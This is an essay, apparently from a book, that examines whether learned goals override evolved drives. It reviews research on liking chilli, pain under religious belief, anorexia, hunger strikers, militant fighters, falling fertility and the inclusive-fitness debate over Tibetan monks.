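Learning to like chilli is a clear example of revaluation. Capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, acts on the nerve endings that detect painful heat, and nearly everyone dislikes it at first. Yet hundreds of millions of people eat chillies every day and enjoy them.

Paul Rozin and Deborah Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, used interviews, observations and taste tests in Mexico and the United States to study how people come to like chilli. They found that regular eaters lose only a little sensitivity to the burn, too little to explain the liking. Most people who liked chilli liked the burn itself, which puts others off. So they had come to like a sensation they once disliked, even though the sensation had changed little.

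People in both countries usually came to like chilli after eating gradually increasing amounts of it. In Mexico, children saw their parents and older siblings enjoying it, and no one had to force them to eat it. Rozin and Schiller considered several causes, including the way chilli improves bland food and the approval of other people. They also suggested that the initial unpleasantness might be part of the attraction, as with a roller coaster, once people learn that they aren't in danger even though their bodies react as if they were.

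The four tests can be applied to eating chilli. Culture supplied the practice, and the inborn aversion was certainly active when a child first tasted a hot sauce. Approval may well have carried the child through the early stages. But an adult who puts chilli on his eggs when he is eating alone isn't seeking approval, and he no longer has an aversion to overcome. Learning has changed what he wants more thoroughly than restraint could. He loses almost nothing by this change, because chilli in ordinary amounts is harmless even though it sets off the inborn aversion. We can't assume that people could learn to enjoy an injury in the same way.

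### Belief and pain

A belief can also change how a painful stimulus feels. In *An fMRI study measuring analgesia enhanced by religion as a belief system* (2008), Katja Wiech, Miguel Farias and colleagues gave painful electric shocks to 12 practising Catholics and 12 atheists and agnostics while scanning their brains. Before and during the shocks, the participants looked at either a painting of the Virgin Mary or a non-religious portrait of a woman by Leonardo da Vinci.

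The Catholics reported less pain when they looked at the Virgin Mary than when they looked at the portrait. The non-believers showed no such difference. The Catholics also had more activity in the right ventrolateral prefrontal cortex when they looked at the religious picture. Other studies associate this region with reinterpreting an emotional event. Wiech and colleagues concluded that the picture helped believers detach themselves from the pain.

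The study's strength is that it compares each person with themselves. If Catholics simply tolerated pain better, or boasted more, they should have reported less pain with both pictures. But they could presumably guess the experiment's purpose, and some may have wanted their faith to help. The brain activity makes it less likely that they were only pretending, but doesn't rule it out. The sample of 24 people is also small.

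The result gives some support to Dawkins's claim that faith protects martyrs against fear, but the experiment measured pain, not fear, and the shocks were brief, safe and voluntary. If faith does protect martyrs in this way, they need less self-control than we imagine.

### Is anorexia nervosa an override?

Anorexia nervosa is an illness in which people persistently eat too little, even when this endangers their lives. Researchers disagree about what drives this behaviour, so it may not be a case of a learned goal overriding hunger, although it looks like one and writers on culture sometimes present it that way.

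On one account, people with anorexia are pursuing a learned goal. A young person absorbs an ideal of thinness or self-discipline, starts to diet, gains praise or a sense of control, and continues. Variation between cultures partly supports this account, but it also shows that the ideal of thinness can't explain every case. Sing Lee and colleagues (1993), in *Fat phobic and non-fat phobic anorexia nervosa*, studied 70 Chinese patients in Hong Kong and found that more than half had no fear of being fat and explained their refusal to eat in other ways.

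Timothy Walsh, in *The enigmatic persistence of anorexia nervosa* (2013), argues that what begins as a goal may turn into a habit. In psychology, a habit is behaviour that a familiar situation sets off and that continues even when the person no longer values its result. To test this idea, Karin Foerde and colleagues, in *Neural mechanisms supporting maladaptive food choices in anorexia nervosa* (2015), gave 21 patients and 21 healthy women a version of the task that Hare had given to dieters. When choosing what to eat, the patients showed more activity than the healthy women in the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain involved in habits.

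If the habit account is right, the behaviour may not pass the third test, because it no longer follows the goal. Many patients want to recover but can't make themselves eat. A learned pattern may be overriding both their hunger and their current aims. However, the dorsal striatum does more than store habits, so the scan alone can't confirm the account.

Genes also affect the risk of anorexia. Hunna Watson and colleagues (2019) compared the genomes of 16,992 people who had had anorexia with those of 55,525 who had not, and found eight regions associated with the illness. The genetic influences overlapped with those on obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, but also with those on metabolism, including how the body handles sugar and fats. Genes for low body weight did not fully account for the metabolic overlap. Watson and colleagues proposed thinking of anorexia as partly a metabolic disorder.

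If some people inherit a body that responds unusually to a shortage of food, they may not have to resist hunger as others do, and the second test is in doubt. But a genetic correlation doesn't show which trait causes which, and each of the eight regions adds very little to anyone's risk. Learning could still play a part, since experience might affect which genetically vulnerable people fall ill. Even so, the inherited risk means we shouldn't treat the illness as a feat of will. Patients may be doing something quite different from healthy people who fast for a cause.

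### The 1981 hunger strike

The case for an override is much stronger when healthy people refused food for a reason they could state and could have stopped. On 1 March 1981 Bobby Sands, an Irish republican held in the Maze prison in Northern Ireland, began a hunger strike. Other prisoners joined at intervals. They wanted the British government to stop treating them as ordinary criminals, and their five demands included the right to wear their own clothes and to refuse prison work. Sands died on 5 May, and nine more men had died by the end of August. Seven of the ten belonged to the Irish Republican Army and three to the Irish National Liberation Army.

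Nobody is born wanting political status, so the goal was learned. The men's deaths are evidence of what they did, so we don't need to rely on their own reports. Their evolved drives were also active, since they suffered hunger and great physical distress and had time to be afraid. A hunger striker faces the decision again at every meal, whereas a soldier who runs into gunfire may act before he can think. Those who continued or joined the strike after Sands's death knew that they could die too.

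The ten deaths show that some people can hold to a learned goal until they die, but not how common this is. The ten men were volunteers and committed members of armed organisations who had already lived through years of prison protest. Some of the other strikers gave up, and in several cases families authorised medical treatment after a man had lost consciousness. The relatives' attachment to the men, rather than the men's own hunger, helped to end the strike on 3 October, when it had become clear that more families would authorise treatment.

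The fourth test is harder to pass. The prisoners belonged to a close group, their supporters filled the streets, and voters had elected Sands to the British Parliament while he was on hunger strike. Once a friend had died, stopping might have felt like betraying him. Loyalty, shame and the hope of honour could all have helped the prisoners resist hunger and fear. We can't tell what effect the political goal would have had without them.

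### Fighters and their causes

Some researchers have tried to measure such motives in people at war. For *The devoted actor's will to fight and the spiritual dimension of human conflict* (2017), Ángel Gómez, Scott Atran and colleagues interviewed a few dozen combatants in northern Iraq. They included Kurdish fighters, Iraqi soldiers and Sunni Arab militiamen fighting the Islamic State, as well as some captured Islamic State fighters. The team also tested similar ideas online with several thousand people in Spain.

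The researchers mainly measured whether people held a "sacred value", which they refused to give up for any material benefit, and identity fusion, a feeling of being one with a group. To measure fusion, they asked people to move a small circle representing themselves towards a larger one representing the group. The most strongly fused people placed their circle entirely inside the larger one. The researchers also asked how far people would go for the value or the group, up to losing their lives or letting their families suffer.

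People who held a sacred value and were fused with a group that shared it were the most willing to make such sacrifices. Fighters also considered a side's spiritual strength, roughly its conviction, more important than its numbers or weapons. The fighters' stated willingness to die deserves more trust than that of the Spanish survey respondents, because the fighters had already risked their lives. But fighters who had fled or been killed could not take part, and combat may have created some of the devotion measured.

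For *Neuroimaging "will to fight" for sacred values* (2019), Nafees Hamid, Clara Pretus and colleagues scanned the brains of 30 Pakistani men in Barcelona who supported a militant Islamist group associated with al-Qaeda. The men rated their willingness to fight and die for various causes, some of which they held sacred. They were more willing to die for the sacred causes, and their dorsolateral prefrontal cortex was less active when they rated those than when they rated the others.

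If the men had been controlling their fear by effort, and if the dlPFC provides that effort, we might have expected more activity there. Hamid and colleagues suggest that people don't weigh what they might lose when a sacred value is involved. An equally simple explanation is that the men had already made up their minds and found the question easy. They also faced no danger in the scanner and so had little fear to restrain, which makes the experiment much better evidence of how people state a commitment than of how they keep one when in danger.

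The men also saw answers they believed came from their peers. When those peers seemed less willing to fight and die, many of the men lowered their own ratings. Peers can evidently influence even a value that people won't trade for money.

### Loyalty to kin and group

That result supports the most common reply to these cases, that such causes succeed because they draw on an evolved loyalty to kin and group. Humans evolved in families and small bands whose members depended on one another. Armies and movements speak of brothers, motherlands and founding fathers, and they put recruits through hardships together. If people come to feel about a battalion as they would about a family, a man who dies for it has acted on one evolved drive over another.

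For *Brothers in Arms* (2014), Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues surveyed 179 members of Libyan battalions that had fought against Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Nearly all were as strongly fused with their battalions as with their families. When they had to say which bond was stronger, 45 per cent of the front-line fighters chose the battalion, compared with 28 per cent of those who had done support work such as driving or repairs.

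However, the same figures show that almost half of the fighters put the battalion above their actual families, which is odd if it mattered only because it felt like a family. Gómez and colleagues likewise report that the most devoted fighters were ready to forsake their kin for their values. Loyalty itself may be inherited, but which loyalty came first depended on something the fighters had learned.

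This loyalty is also unlikely to serve inclusive fitness in most cases. If a man dies to save ten comrades who are no more closely related to him than anyone else in the population, their survival does not offset the loss of the children he would have had. His relatives might gain from his reputation, but that needs evidence in each case. An evolved drive can therefore explain why he fights even if his death does not increase his inclusive fitness.

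If loyalty to comrades overcomes the fear of death, people should stop taking risks when their comrades give up the cause. If the cause itself motivates them, some should carry on alone or even turn against their old companions. Defenders of the loyalty explanation could say that a lone fighter is loyal to an imagined group, but then it is hard to see what behaviour would count against their explanation. The studies in Iraq, Libya and Barcelona don't show which explanation is right, because nearly everyone in them still had a group to be loyal to.

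## Why do people have fewer children than they could raise?

Most people in rich countries could feed and bring up more children than they have. Demographers usually measure fertility with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime if current birth rates at each age continued. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. A rich country needs a rate of about 2.1 to replace its population, and more than half of all countries are below that, according to the sustainable development institute IISD (2024). IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (2026) reports that the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick argued in August 2026 that the world as a whole has probably fallen below replacement already. The UN's central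 projection is that this will happen in about two decades.

South Korea's fertility rate fell to 0.72 in 2023, then the lowest in the world, according to *South Korea's birthrate, the world's lowest, rises again* (The Straits Times, 2026). The final figures for 2025 were 0.8 nationally and 0.63 in Seoul (The Korea Times, *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025*, 2026). The national rate reached 0.9 in the third quarter of 2026 (The Korea Times, *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record*, 2026). If the rate stayed at 0.8, each generation would be less than two fifths the size of the one before (0.8 ÷ 2.1 = 0.38).

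The Korean figure is low partly because women are having children later. Between 2020 and 2025, births per 1,000 women fell from 30.6 to 21.2 among those aged 25 to 29 and rose from 42.3 to 52.1 among those aged 35 to 39. When women postpone having children, the rate for a given year falls below the number they will eventually have. The figure of 0.8 therefore probably understates how many children Korean women will have, though hardly by enough to bring the number near 2.1.

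### Why low fertility is a puzzle

It is puzzling that people in the richest societies in history have far fewer children than they could raise. Having fewer than is physically possible is not puzzling in itself, because parents who can feed only five children may leave more grandchildren by having five than by having ten.

In many small-scale societies, wealthier people have more children, according to *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries*. It also cites many studies that found no link or the opposite one, especially where people depend on markets. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* (Varas Enríquez, McKerracher and Montalva Rivera, 2022) studied 6,802 Chilean women born in the 1960s, who had their children in the middle of the country's fertility decline. Women of higher social position had fewer children.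 They started later, had them closer together and stopped sooner.

*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran, 2016) separates three questions: why some people began to have fewer children, why low fertility spread to everyone else, and why it persists even though people with large families contribute more members to the next generation. A theory can answer one of these questions and fail to answer the others.

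### Sex and status without children

Many evolutionary psychologists think that people inherited drives for sex and status but no drive to have a certain number of children. In the past, sex led to children, and status helped people marry and raise those children. Modern contraception lets people have sex without having children. Colleran mentions this view but doesn't pursue it, because its supporters have produced almost no theoretical work on fertility decline.

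The timing of fertility decline is a problem for explanations that rely on modern contraceptives. Alvergne and Stevens (2021), in *Cultural change beyond adoption dynamics*, point out that European fertility began to fall about two centuries before the pill went on sale. Fertility also remains high in much of sub-Saharan Africa, even where people can get modern contraceptives. Colleran adds that contraceptive users there often have more children than non-users. One reason may be that many women use contraception to space their births or, in rural Gambia, to recover between pregnancies.

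Before the pill, and in many places since, couples relied heavily on withdrawal. Unlike the pill, withdrawal requires some restraint at a moment of strong desire, and abstinence requires more. Europe's early decline in birth rates may therefore have involved many acts of restraint that later contraceptives made unnecessary. An inherited desire for sex also can't explain why those couples wanted fewer children.

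Competition for status might explain why people have fewer children than they could raise. Colleran says that only one person can become the chief executive, but most people can become parents. If reaching a high position takes years of study and long hours, people who pursue it will tend to have children late or not at all. They are then following an evolved drive for status in surroundings where it no longer leads to more children, much as the Efe smokers followed a craving.

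### Fewer children, each given more

Parents may also have fewer children so that they can give each one more. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* lists several reasons why this matters more in modern economies. Children no longer support themselves by working, and preparing them for skilled jobs takes many years of schooling. They are also less likely to die young, so the money and time parents spend on them are more likely to help them as adults.

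The theory comes in two versions. In one, small families are adaptive because well-educated and wealthy descendants will eventually leave more descendants. In the other, which the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan developed, parents inherited a tendency to seek wealth and status for themselves and their children. This tendency used to increase the number of descendants people had, but now it mostly increases their descendants' incomes.

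Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012) tested the two versions against each other in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*. They studied 13,672 people born in a hospital in Uppsala, Sweden, between 1915 and 1929, and used national registers to trace their descendants up to 2009.

People from small families did better at school and at work. People from families of seven or more children had school marks 0.33 standard deviations lower, and incomes 0.21 lower, than those from families of one or two. The gap in university entry was larger, equivalent to 0.96 standard deviations. Small families helped most when the parents already had a high social position. The educational advantage faded over the generations but was still detectable among the parents' great-grandchildren. Family size explained 2.0 per cent of the variation in education among the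 people born in 1915–1929, 1.1 per cent among their children and 0.3 per cent among their grandchildren.

None of this led to more descendants. The grandchildren and great-grandchildren of parents with small families were no more likely to survive childhood or marry, and they didn't have more children.

Goodman and colleagues also estimated the long-term fitness of each person in the original group. They multiplied the number of further children each living descendant could expect to have by that descendant's relatedness to the person, then added up the results. For example, three grandchildren who could each expect 1.6 more children would add 3 × 1.6 × ¼ = 1.2 to the total. The total rose in almost a straight line with the number of children a person had. If moderate families were best in the long run, it should have levelled off or fallen among people with many children. The average person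 had 1.7 children, far fewer than would have left the most descendants.

These comparisons are between different people, and those who had many children may have been healthier or fonder of family life, so we can't tell from the study exactly what a given couple would have gained from another child. But for the adaptive explanation to hold, such differences would have to hide a benefit of small families that didn't appear in the reproduction of any later generation. Small, rich families might also gain an advantage in some future crisis, but Colleran notes that modellers had great difficulty finding conditions in which this would happen.

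The Swedish results are therefore strong evidence against the adaptive version, at least for that time and place. They fit Kaplan's version, but they don't show what the parents wanted, because children would benefit from being in a small family whether their parents kept it small to help them or for other reasons.

### Learning family size from others

People might also have small families because those around them do. Regional histories give some support to this idea. Once fertility began to fall in one part of a European country, it soon fell in neighbouring regions with the same language or culture, even if they were less developed.

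Theorists have suggested how such a norm could spread even though it reduces genetic fitness. In one model that Colleran reviews, parents teach their children to value education, and through education the children meet teachers and others who prefer small families. The preference for small families then spreads along with the preference for schooling. As in the earlier model of parents and prominent adults, the practice can spread because people learn from adults other than their parents. But most of these models assume that high-status people already have fewer children, so they can explain why low fertility spreads but not why it started.

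Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014), in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, looked for such influence among 1,995 women in 21 villages and a town in rural Poland. Those over 45 had had 3.81 children on average, compared with 2.16 for Polish women born in 1949.

A woman whose education was one standard deviation above her community's average had about 13 per cent fewer children. Women also had about 18 per cent fewer children for each standard deviation increase in their community's average education, whatever their own education. The researchers' model predicted 3.25 children per woman in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated. They concluded that the community's education had the larger effect, but the margins of error overlap (8 to 19 per cent for the woman's own education and 10 to 26 per cent for the community's),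 so it is safer to say that both matter.

The study found that women without a university education had fewer children and better-educated friends where more of their neighbours had a university education. If this pattern came from parents competing to invest in their children, highly educated women should have responded most to educated surroundings, but the study found no sign of that. These results fit social learning better than a theory in which each couple considers only its own circumstances.

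Other results were less favourable to social learning. Theorists had predicted that women in educated communities would have fewer relatives and more people of their own generation among their contacts, but Colleran and colleagues found neither. They surveyed the women at only one time, so they can't rule out that women who already wanted small families chose educated friends. They allowed for household wealth, farming and population density, but educated communities may have differed in other ways.

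### First use of contraception in Ethiopia

The strongest evidence against social transmission comes from a study of the early spread of contraception in four villages in southern Ethiopia. *Social Transmission and the Spread of Modern Contraception in Rural Ethiopia* (Alvergne, Gibson and colleagues, 2011) records when each of 936 women first used a modern method, if she ever did. The first women did so in 1995, and by 2008 nearly 19 per cent of women of reproductive age had. Women and their husbands also named their closest friends, so the researchers could check whether a woman's friends, or the wives of her husband's friends, had used contraception before she did.

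A woman's own circumstances predicted her choice much better than her friends' behaviour:

- Each additional living child raised the odds that she would start using contraception by 43 per cent.
- Women who had been to school had about twice the odds of those who hadn't.
- Orthodox Christians had about a fifth of the odds of Muslims.

Once the researchers had accounted for such things, knowing whether a woman's friends or nearest neighbours used contraception barely helped predict whether she did. Popular women were no more likely to use it, and they didn't seem to influence others. Friends' use mattered somewhat more for women who already had many children, which suggests that some of those women wanted information rather than an example to follow.

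About 86 per cent of the women who adopted contraception had no users among their friends at the time, but chance alone could explain this figure. If one woman in 20 has used contraception, a woman with three friends who starts at a random time has an 86 per cent chance of having no user among them (0.95³ = 0.86). The comparison of statistical models is better evidence that friends had little influence.

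These results count against copying among friends more than against cultural influence in general, since friends are only one source of culture. Religion strongly predicted contraceptive use, and people learn religious rules from others. No women in these villages continued studying after marriage, so any effect of schooling didn't come from postponing births to finish a course. It could have come through their teachers. Women who often listened to the radio were also more likely to have used contraception, although the researchers only knew how often they listened in the year of the survey.

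Colleran's distinction between origin and spread may explain part of the difference between Ethiopia and Poland. In Ethiopia, the first women to use contraception had few examples to copy but strong reasons of their own, since they already had 3.7 children on average. In Poland, less educated women could already see many small families around them. The two studies aren't directly comparable, though, because the Ethiopian study measured first use of contraception and the Polish study measured the number of children.

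Alvergne and Stevens conclude from a wider set of studies that there is no direct causal evidence yet that people have smaller families because they copy prestigious people. There is also little support for the idea that relatives discourage contraception. In Tanzania, women with maternal relatives nearby were more likely to use it, and in The Gambia the presence of relatives made no difference. Worldwide, about one in five women who have used a modern contraceptive stop while they still want to avoid pregnancy, most often because of side effects.

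### Will large families take over again?

If people who have large families pass on the tendency, whether by genes or by upbringing, their descendants should make up a growing share of the population and fertility should rise again. Suppose that a tenth of couples have four children each, while the rest average 1.5. If each group's children go on to have families of the same size as their parents did, the large-family group will make up 23 per cent of the next generation and 44 per cent of the one after. The average number of children per couple will rise from 1.75 to 2.6 over those two generations.

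The forecast changes if some of the children leave the group and adopt the majority's family size. If half of them leave, the group only replaces itself (4 × ½ = 2). If more than half leave, it shrinks. Ignoring early deaths and marriages between groups, a high-fertility group grows only if:

children per couple × share who stay > 2

The Old Order Anabaptists in the United States, whom Colleran mentions, have kept their fertility high within a low-fertility society. They are relatively isolated, so their children probably see fewer small families. A community that sends its children to ordinary schools and workplaces may find it harder to keep them in the group.

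*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models populations in which people learn lifestyles from their parents and from others. In the first version, 80 per cent of the population starts with an inherited preference for low fertility, and the low-fertility lifestyle spreads among them. Children's preferences closely resemble their parents', so people who prefer large families eventually take over. In the second version, new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing and people can have several preferences that affect family size. A person whose parents resisted one such lifestyle may still adopt the next, and fertility can stay low. The model's forecast therefore depends on whether culture keeps producing new reasons to have few children.

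The forecasts also depend on how closely children's family sizes match their parents', which is less than the simple example assumes. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* cites early British correlations between mothers' and daughters' family sizes of 0.04 to 0.21, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Kolk and colleagues say that the association has since grown. But a large French study, *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, found that, after allowing for social and economic differences, the link was half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the late 1920s. If that trend is general, large families will take longer to predominate.

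Genes could also influence how many children people have. Goodman and colleagues found that people with more children left more descendants, so any inherited trait that leads people to have more children should become more common. But they had no genetic data, so they couldn't say whether this was happening. Contraception meets some of the conditions for genetic resistance to spread, because it affects many people and has lasted for generations. A stronger fondness for babies might be enough to provide this resistance, and it wouldn't prevent anyone from learning useful skills. But such a change would take many generations, and the culture could change repeatedly in that time.

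Large families could become the norm in the long run, but only if enough of the children raised in them want large families too. South Korea's recent rise in fertility came much too quickly to be evidence of this. The rate rose from 0.72 to 0.9 in less than three years, and officials attribute the increase in births to more marriages, a larger population in their thirties and more positive attitudes to having children. A larger population in their thirties raises total births more than it raises the fertility rate, which already takes age into account. Marriages and attitudes are therefore better explanations for the rise in the rate, and both can reverse. Marois and Lutz (2026), in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy*, are among the researchers who doubt that a lasting recovery is coming.

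### Are people overriding a desire for children?

Contraception lets people satisfy sexual desire while having fewer children, which can lower their genetic fitness. They are overriding an evolved drive only if they also inherited a desire for children and are acting against it.

It isn't clear that people have an evolved desire for children. Ancestors who wanted sex and cared for the resulting babies would have had children whether or not they had wished for them beforehand, so selection need not have produced a separate desire for children, let alone for a particular number. However, the demographer Kohler says in *Six Myths and Truths about Fertility in the West* that many studies have found a deeply rooted motivation to become a parent, and that people still devote a great deal of time and money to parenthood as the costs rise. This is good evidence that the desire is strong, but weaker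 evidence that it is inherited, because people also learn from others to value parenthood.

One child might be enough to satisfy even an inherited desire for children. *My simple model of fertility decline* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, compares parents to a dog owner who loves one dog and doesn't want a second. One child can absorb as much affection as its parents want to give. If this is right, parents who stop at one aren't resisting an inherited desire, although their fitness is lower than it could be. The idea doesn't explain why some people who want children have none.

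Many South Koreans seem to have fewer children than they want. In a 2024 government survey, people said that they would ideally have 1.89 children on average, more than twice that year's fertility rate. But these answers don't necessarily reflect a strong desire for children, since some respondents may have given the number that their society considers normal. Postponed births also make the gap look larger than it is.

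An unmet desire for children isn't necessarily an override either. A couple who can't afford a home, or a woman who hasn't found a partner, may be unable to have the children they want. The clearest override would be someone who longs for a baby and could have one, but decides against it for a learned goal such as a career or a political principle. Even then, the career might appeal because of an evolved drive for status. If so, the case would fail the fourth test. Researchers can't use birth rates to tell these people from those who are content with one child. To find out how common overrides are, they would need to ask the same people over several years how much they wanted a child, whether they could have had one, and why they decided not to.

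## Does lifelong celibacy reduce genetic fitness or serve it?

Unlike most couples who use contraception, a monk who keeps his vows has neither sex nor children, but his brothers and sisters share many of his genes and can pass them on. If they raise enough extra children because he became a monk, his family may lose nothing genetically, and his parents may even gain. Lifelong celibacy may therefore not work against genes, even though it looks like the clearest case of culture doing so. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested this in 1974, but for decades nobody checked whether families with a monk had more descendants.

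Tibetan Buddhism is a good test because it kept so many men from having children. *Tibetan Buddhism and Mass Monasticism* (Goldstein, 2010) describes a system meant to recruit very large numbers of monks and keep them celibate for life.

### Monks and their brothers

Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022), in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, studied Amdo Tibetans, who farm and herd yaks and sheep in Gansu Province in western China. Their 2017 survey covered 530 households in 21 villages and recorded 268 living monks but only five nuns.

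First-born sons in these villages usually inherit the parental household. Monks are mostly later-born sons and inherit nothing, so a family with two sons, one of them a monk, doesn't have to divide its land and animals. Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2022) found in *Monks relax sibling competition over parental resources in Tibetan populations* that men with a monk brother were wealthier than men whose brothers were not monks.

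Micheletti and colleagues found that men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men with only lay brothers, and about as many as men with no brothers. This suggests that a monk helps his brothers mainly by not competing with them, rather than by sending home gifts or lending them prestige. Monks' sisters had no more children than other women, but the wives of monks' brothers had their first child 1.3 years earlier than other wives.

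Micheletti and colleagues also found that men with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other fathers, although the monk presumably had no children. They concluded that sending a son to the monastery served the father's genetic interests.

### How much must the brothers gain?

For celibacy to serve genetic fitness, the monk's brothers must have enough extra children to make up for those he would have had. Micheletti and colleagues built a mathematical model to work out when this happens. The model treats the tendency to become a monk as genetically inherited. The researchers think it is probably learned, and they made this assumption only to calculate whose genetic interests celibacy serves.

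In the first version of the model, monks simply drop out of the competition for wives. Selection never favours celibacy in this case, because the opportunity a monk gives up may go to any man in the area, including men unrelated to him. In the second version, monks also make their own brothers more successful. If c is the monk's loss and b is his brothers' gain, parents benefit when:

b > c

Parents are equally related to all their sons, so they do just as well genetically from a grandchild by one son as from a grandchild by another. The monk is more closely related to his own children than to his brother's. In the simplest case, where young men move away and don't compete with relatives, his inclusive fitness rises only if:

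½ × b > c

For celibacy to serve the monk's genetic fitness, his brothers' gain must therefore be more than twice his loss. If men stay near home, the gain must be even larger, because the brothers then succeed partly at the expense of other relatives.

Suppose a monk would otherwise have had two children, and his celibacy allows his brothers to have three more between them. His parents gain one grandchild overall, but the monk loses 2 × ½ = 1 copy of his genome and gains only 3 × ¼ = ¾ of a copy through his nieces and nephews. Whenever the brothers' gain is between one and two times the monk's loss, celibacy serves the parents' genetic interests but not his. In the model, parents therefore choose celibacy for more boys than would choose it for themselves. Even so, only a minority become monks, because having a monk brother is less of an advantage when most rivals have one too.

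### Who makes the decision?

Parents in these villages sent boys to the monastery at about 7 to 10 years old. *Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) puts monks at about 15 per cent of local males. According to *A History of Modern Tibet, Volume 4*, the overwhelming majority of Tibetan monks were placed in monasteries by their parents between the ages of about 7 and 12, with little attention to what the boys wanted. Study Buddhism's *Western Versus Traditional Tibetan Spiritual Students* instead describes the decision as always mutual, and says either side could propose it.

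Some boys surely wanted to enter the monastery, and Micheletti and colleagues list a child's interest in monks among the reasons families gave. But an eight-year-old who agrees to celibacy can't weigh it against a sexual desire he hasn't yet felt. By the time he feels it, he lives apart from women and has trained for no other life. Zhou and colleagues (2025) report that monks who leave face public disapproval and exclusion, though more have left in recent years.

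The parents didn't need to think about grandchildren either. Some wanted religious merit, and some followed a lama's advice about a son who had been ill. Others were too poor to support another child or wanted to keep their land and herds together. Keeping land and herds together is the motive closest to the model, but these parents were trying to preserve property rather than maximise their descendants.

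### Is 1.75 enough?

*No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits* (Von Pein, Harper and Zietsch, 2023) argued that the results did not meet the model's own condition. If a man with a lay brother has one unit of children, two lay brothers have two units between them. A man with a monk brother has 1.75 units, and the monk has none. On these figures, parents of two sons would have fewer grandchildren if they sent one to the monastery. Parents of three sons would have more if both remaining brothers benefited (2 × 1.75 = 3.5 units, against 3), but few families had three sons, because the government had limited families to three children since the late 1980s.

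Von Pein and colleagues also thought the comparison of fathers was confounded. First-born sons rarely became monks, so a man with one son was very unlikely to be a monk's father, but the comparison group included such men. They expected men with one son to have more daughters, and calculated that women in the sample had about half as many recorded children as men. If so, such men would have had fewer grandchildren for reasons unrelated to having a monk as a son. A fair test would include only men with at least two sons.

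Von Pein and colleagues couldn't run this test because the public dataset left out the number of sons and several other variables. They asked for the full data and got no answer, then were refused through the journal on privacy grounds. They also found an impossible figure in the supplementary tables: the mean age at first birth for all women was lower than the mean for either of the two groups that made up the total. A correction by Micheletti and colleagues (2023) replaced these figures.

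### The reply

Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) explained in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* that publishing the missing variables would make 43 per cent of the grandfathers identifiable. That is a good reason to withhold them, but it means outsiders have to rely on analyses run by the people whose work they are questioning.

The reply included two new analyses. The first compared 134 first-born men who each had exactly one younger brother. The 63 whose brother was a monk had 1.59 times as many children as the 71 whose brother was not. This comparison is fairer than the original because all the men had the same birth order and number of brothers. However, the margin of error is wide, from 1.12 to 2.27.

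A ratio of 1.59 is even further below 2, but Micheletti and colleagues answered that it didn't need to reach 2, because younger brothers had fewer children anyway. Among laymen with a brother, first-borns averaged 1.08 children and younger brothers 0.45. Their figures give the following totals:

- Two lay sons: 1.08 + 0.45 = 1.53 grandchildren
- One lay son with a monk brother: 1.08 × 1.59 = 1.72 grandchildren

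By this calculation, the parents gain about 0.19 of a grandchild. The logic is right, since a family gives up only the children this particular son would have had. But the numbers are too weak to support the conclusion.

Many of the younger brothers had probably not finished having children, because the survey included men born as late as 2000. With a ratio of 1.59, the parents gain only if a younger son who stayed at home would eventually have less than 59 per cent as many children as his elder brother. The figure in the survey was 42 per cent (0.45 ÷ 1.08), but it would rise over time if younger brothers had fewer children only because of their age.

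The averages also don't come from the 134 men used to calculate the ratio. The figure of 1.08 may already include men with monk brothers, in which case multiplying it by 1.59 counts part of the benefit twice. If the share of men with monk brothers was the same as among the 134, first-borns with a lay brother would average about 0.85 children. The totals would then be almost equal, at 1.30 and 1.34.

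The second new analysis was the test of fathers that von Pein and colleagues had asked for. Among 236 men with at least two sons, those with a monk son had an estimated 14 per cent more grandchildren, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.361). The estimate was close to the original, and Micheletti and colleagues suggested that the smaller sample might explain the loss of significance. They also rejected the claim that women had fewer children than men, giving averages of 1.64 for women and 1.53 for men.

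The result's margin of error, which runs from 14 per cent fewer grandchildren to 51 per cent more, is more informative than its p-value. A father of two sons and a daughter would expect to lose about a third of his grandchildren if one son became a monk and did nothing for his siblings. The data don't show that fathers gained grandchildren, but they are evidence against a loss that large, unless families with monks differed in some other way that gave them more grandchildren.

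We should also be cautious because, in the original analysis of fathers, men with three or more children had about 9 per cent fewer living grandchildren than men with one child, after adjustment for other factors. If extra children don't add grandchildren in these data, it isn't surprising that sending a son to the monastery doesn't reduce the number of grandchildren.

Micheletti and colleagues added that equal numbers of grandchildren would fit their model too. If sending a son gave parents an advantage, more parents would do it until the advantage disappeared. They thought the practice had probably reached this point, because the government closed the monasteries in 1958 and the practice recovered quickly when they reopened around 1980. This prediction is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since either a gain or no difference would support it. The prediction also fits poorly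 with the original paper, which presented a 15 per cent gain as evidence.

### Celibacy in 352 societies

If families use celibacy to reduce rivalry between siblings, it should be more common where that rivalry is strong. *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices* (Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace, 2026) looked for this pattern in ethnographic records of 352 societies. Mace also worked on the Tibetan study. The team found lifelong religious celibacy in 51 societies and had enough data to include 333 in their main models.

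The clearest result was that celibacy was more common in monogamous societies than in polygynous ones, where men can have several wives. Across societies ranked from polygyny through monogamy to polyandry, where women can have several husbands, celibacy very probably became more likely (the model's probability was more than 99 per cent). Celibacy was also probably more common where people inherited land (89 per cent).

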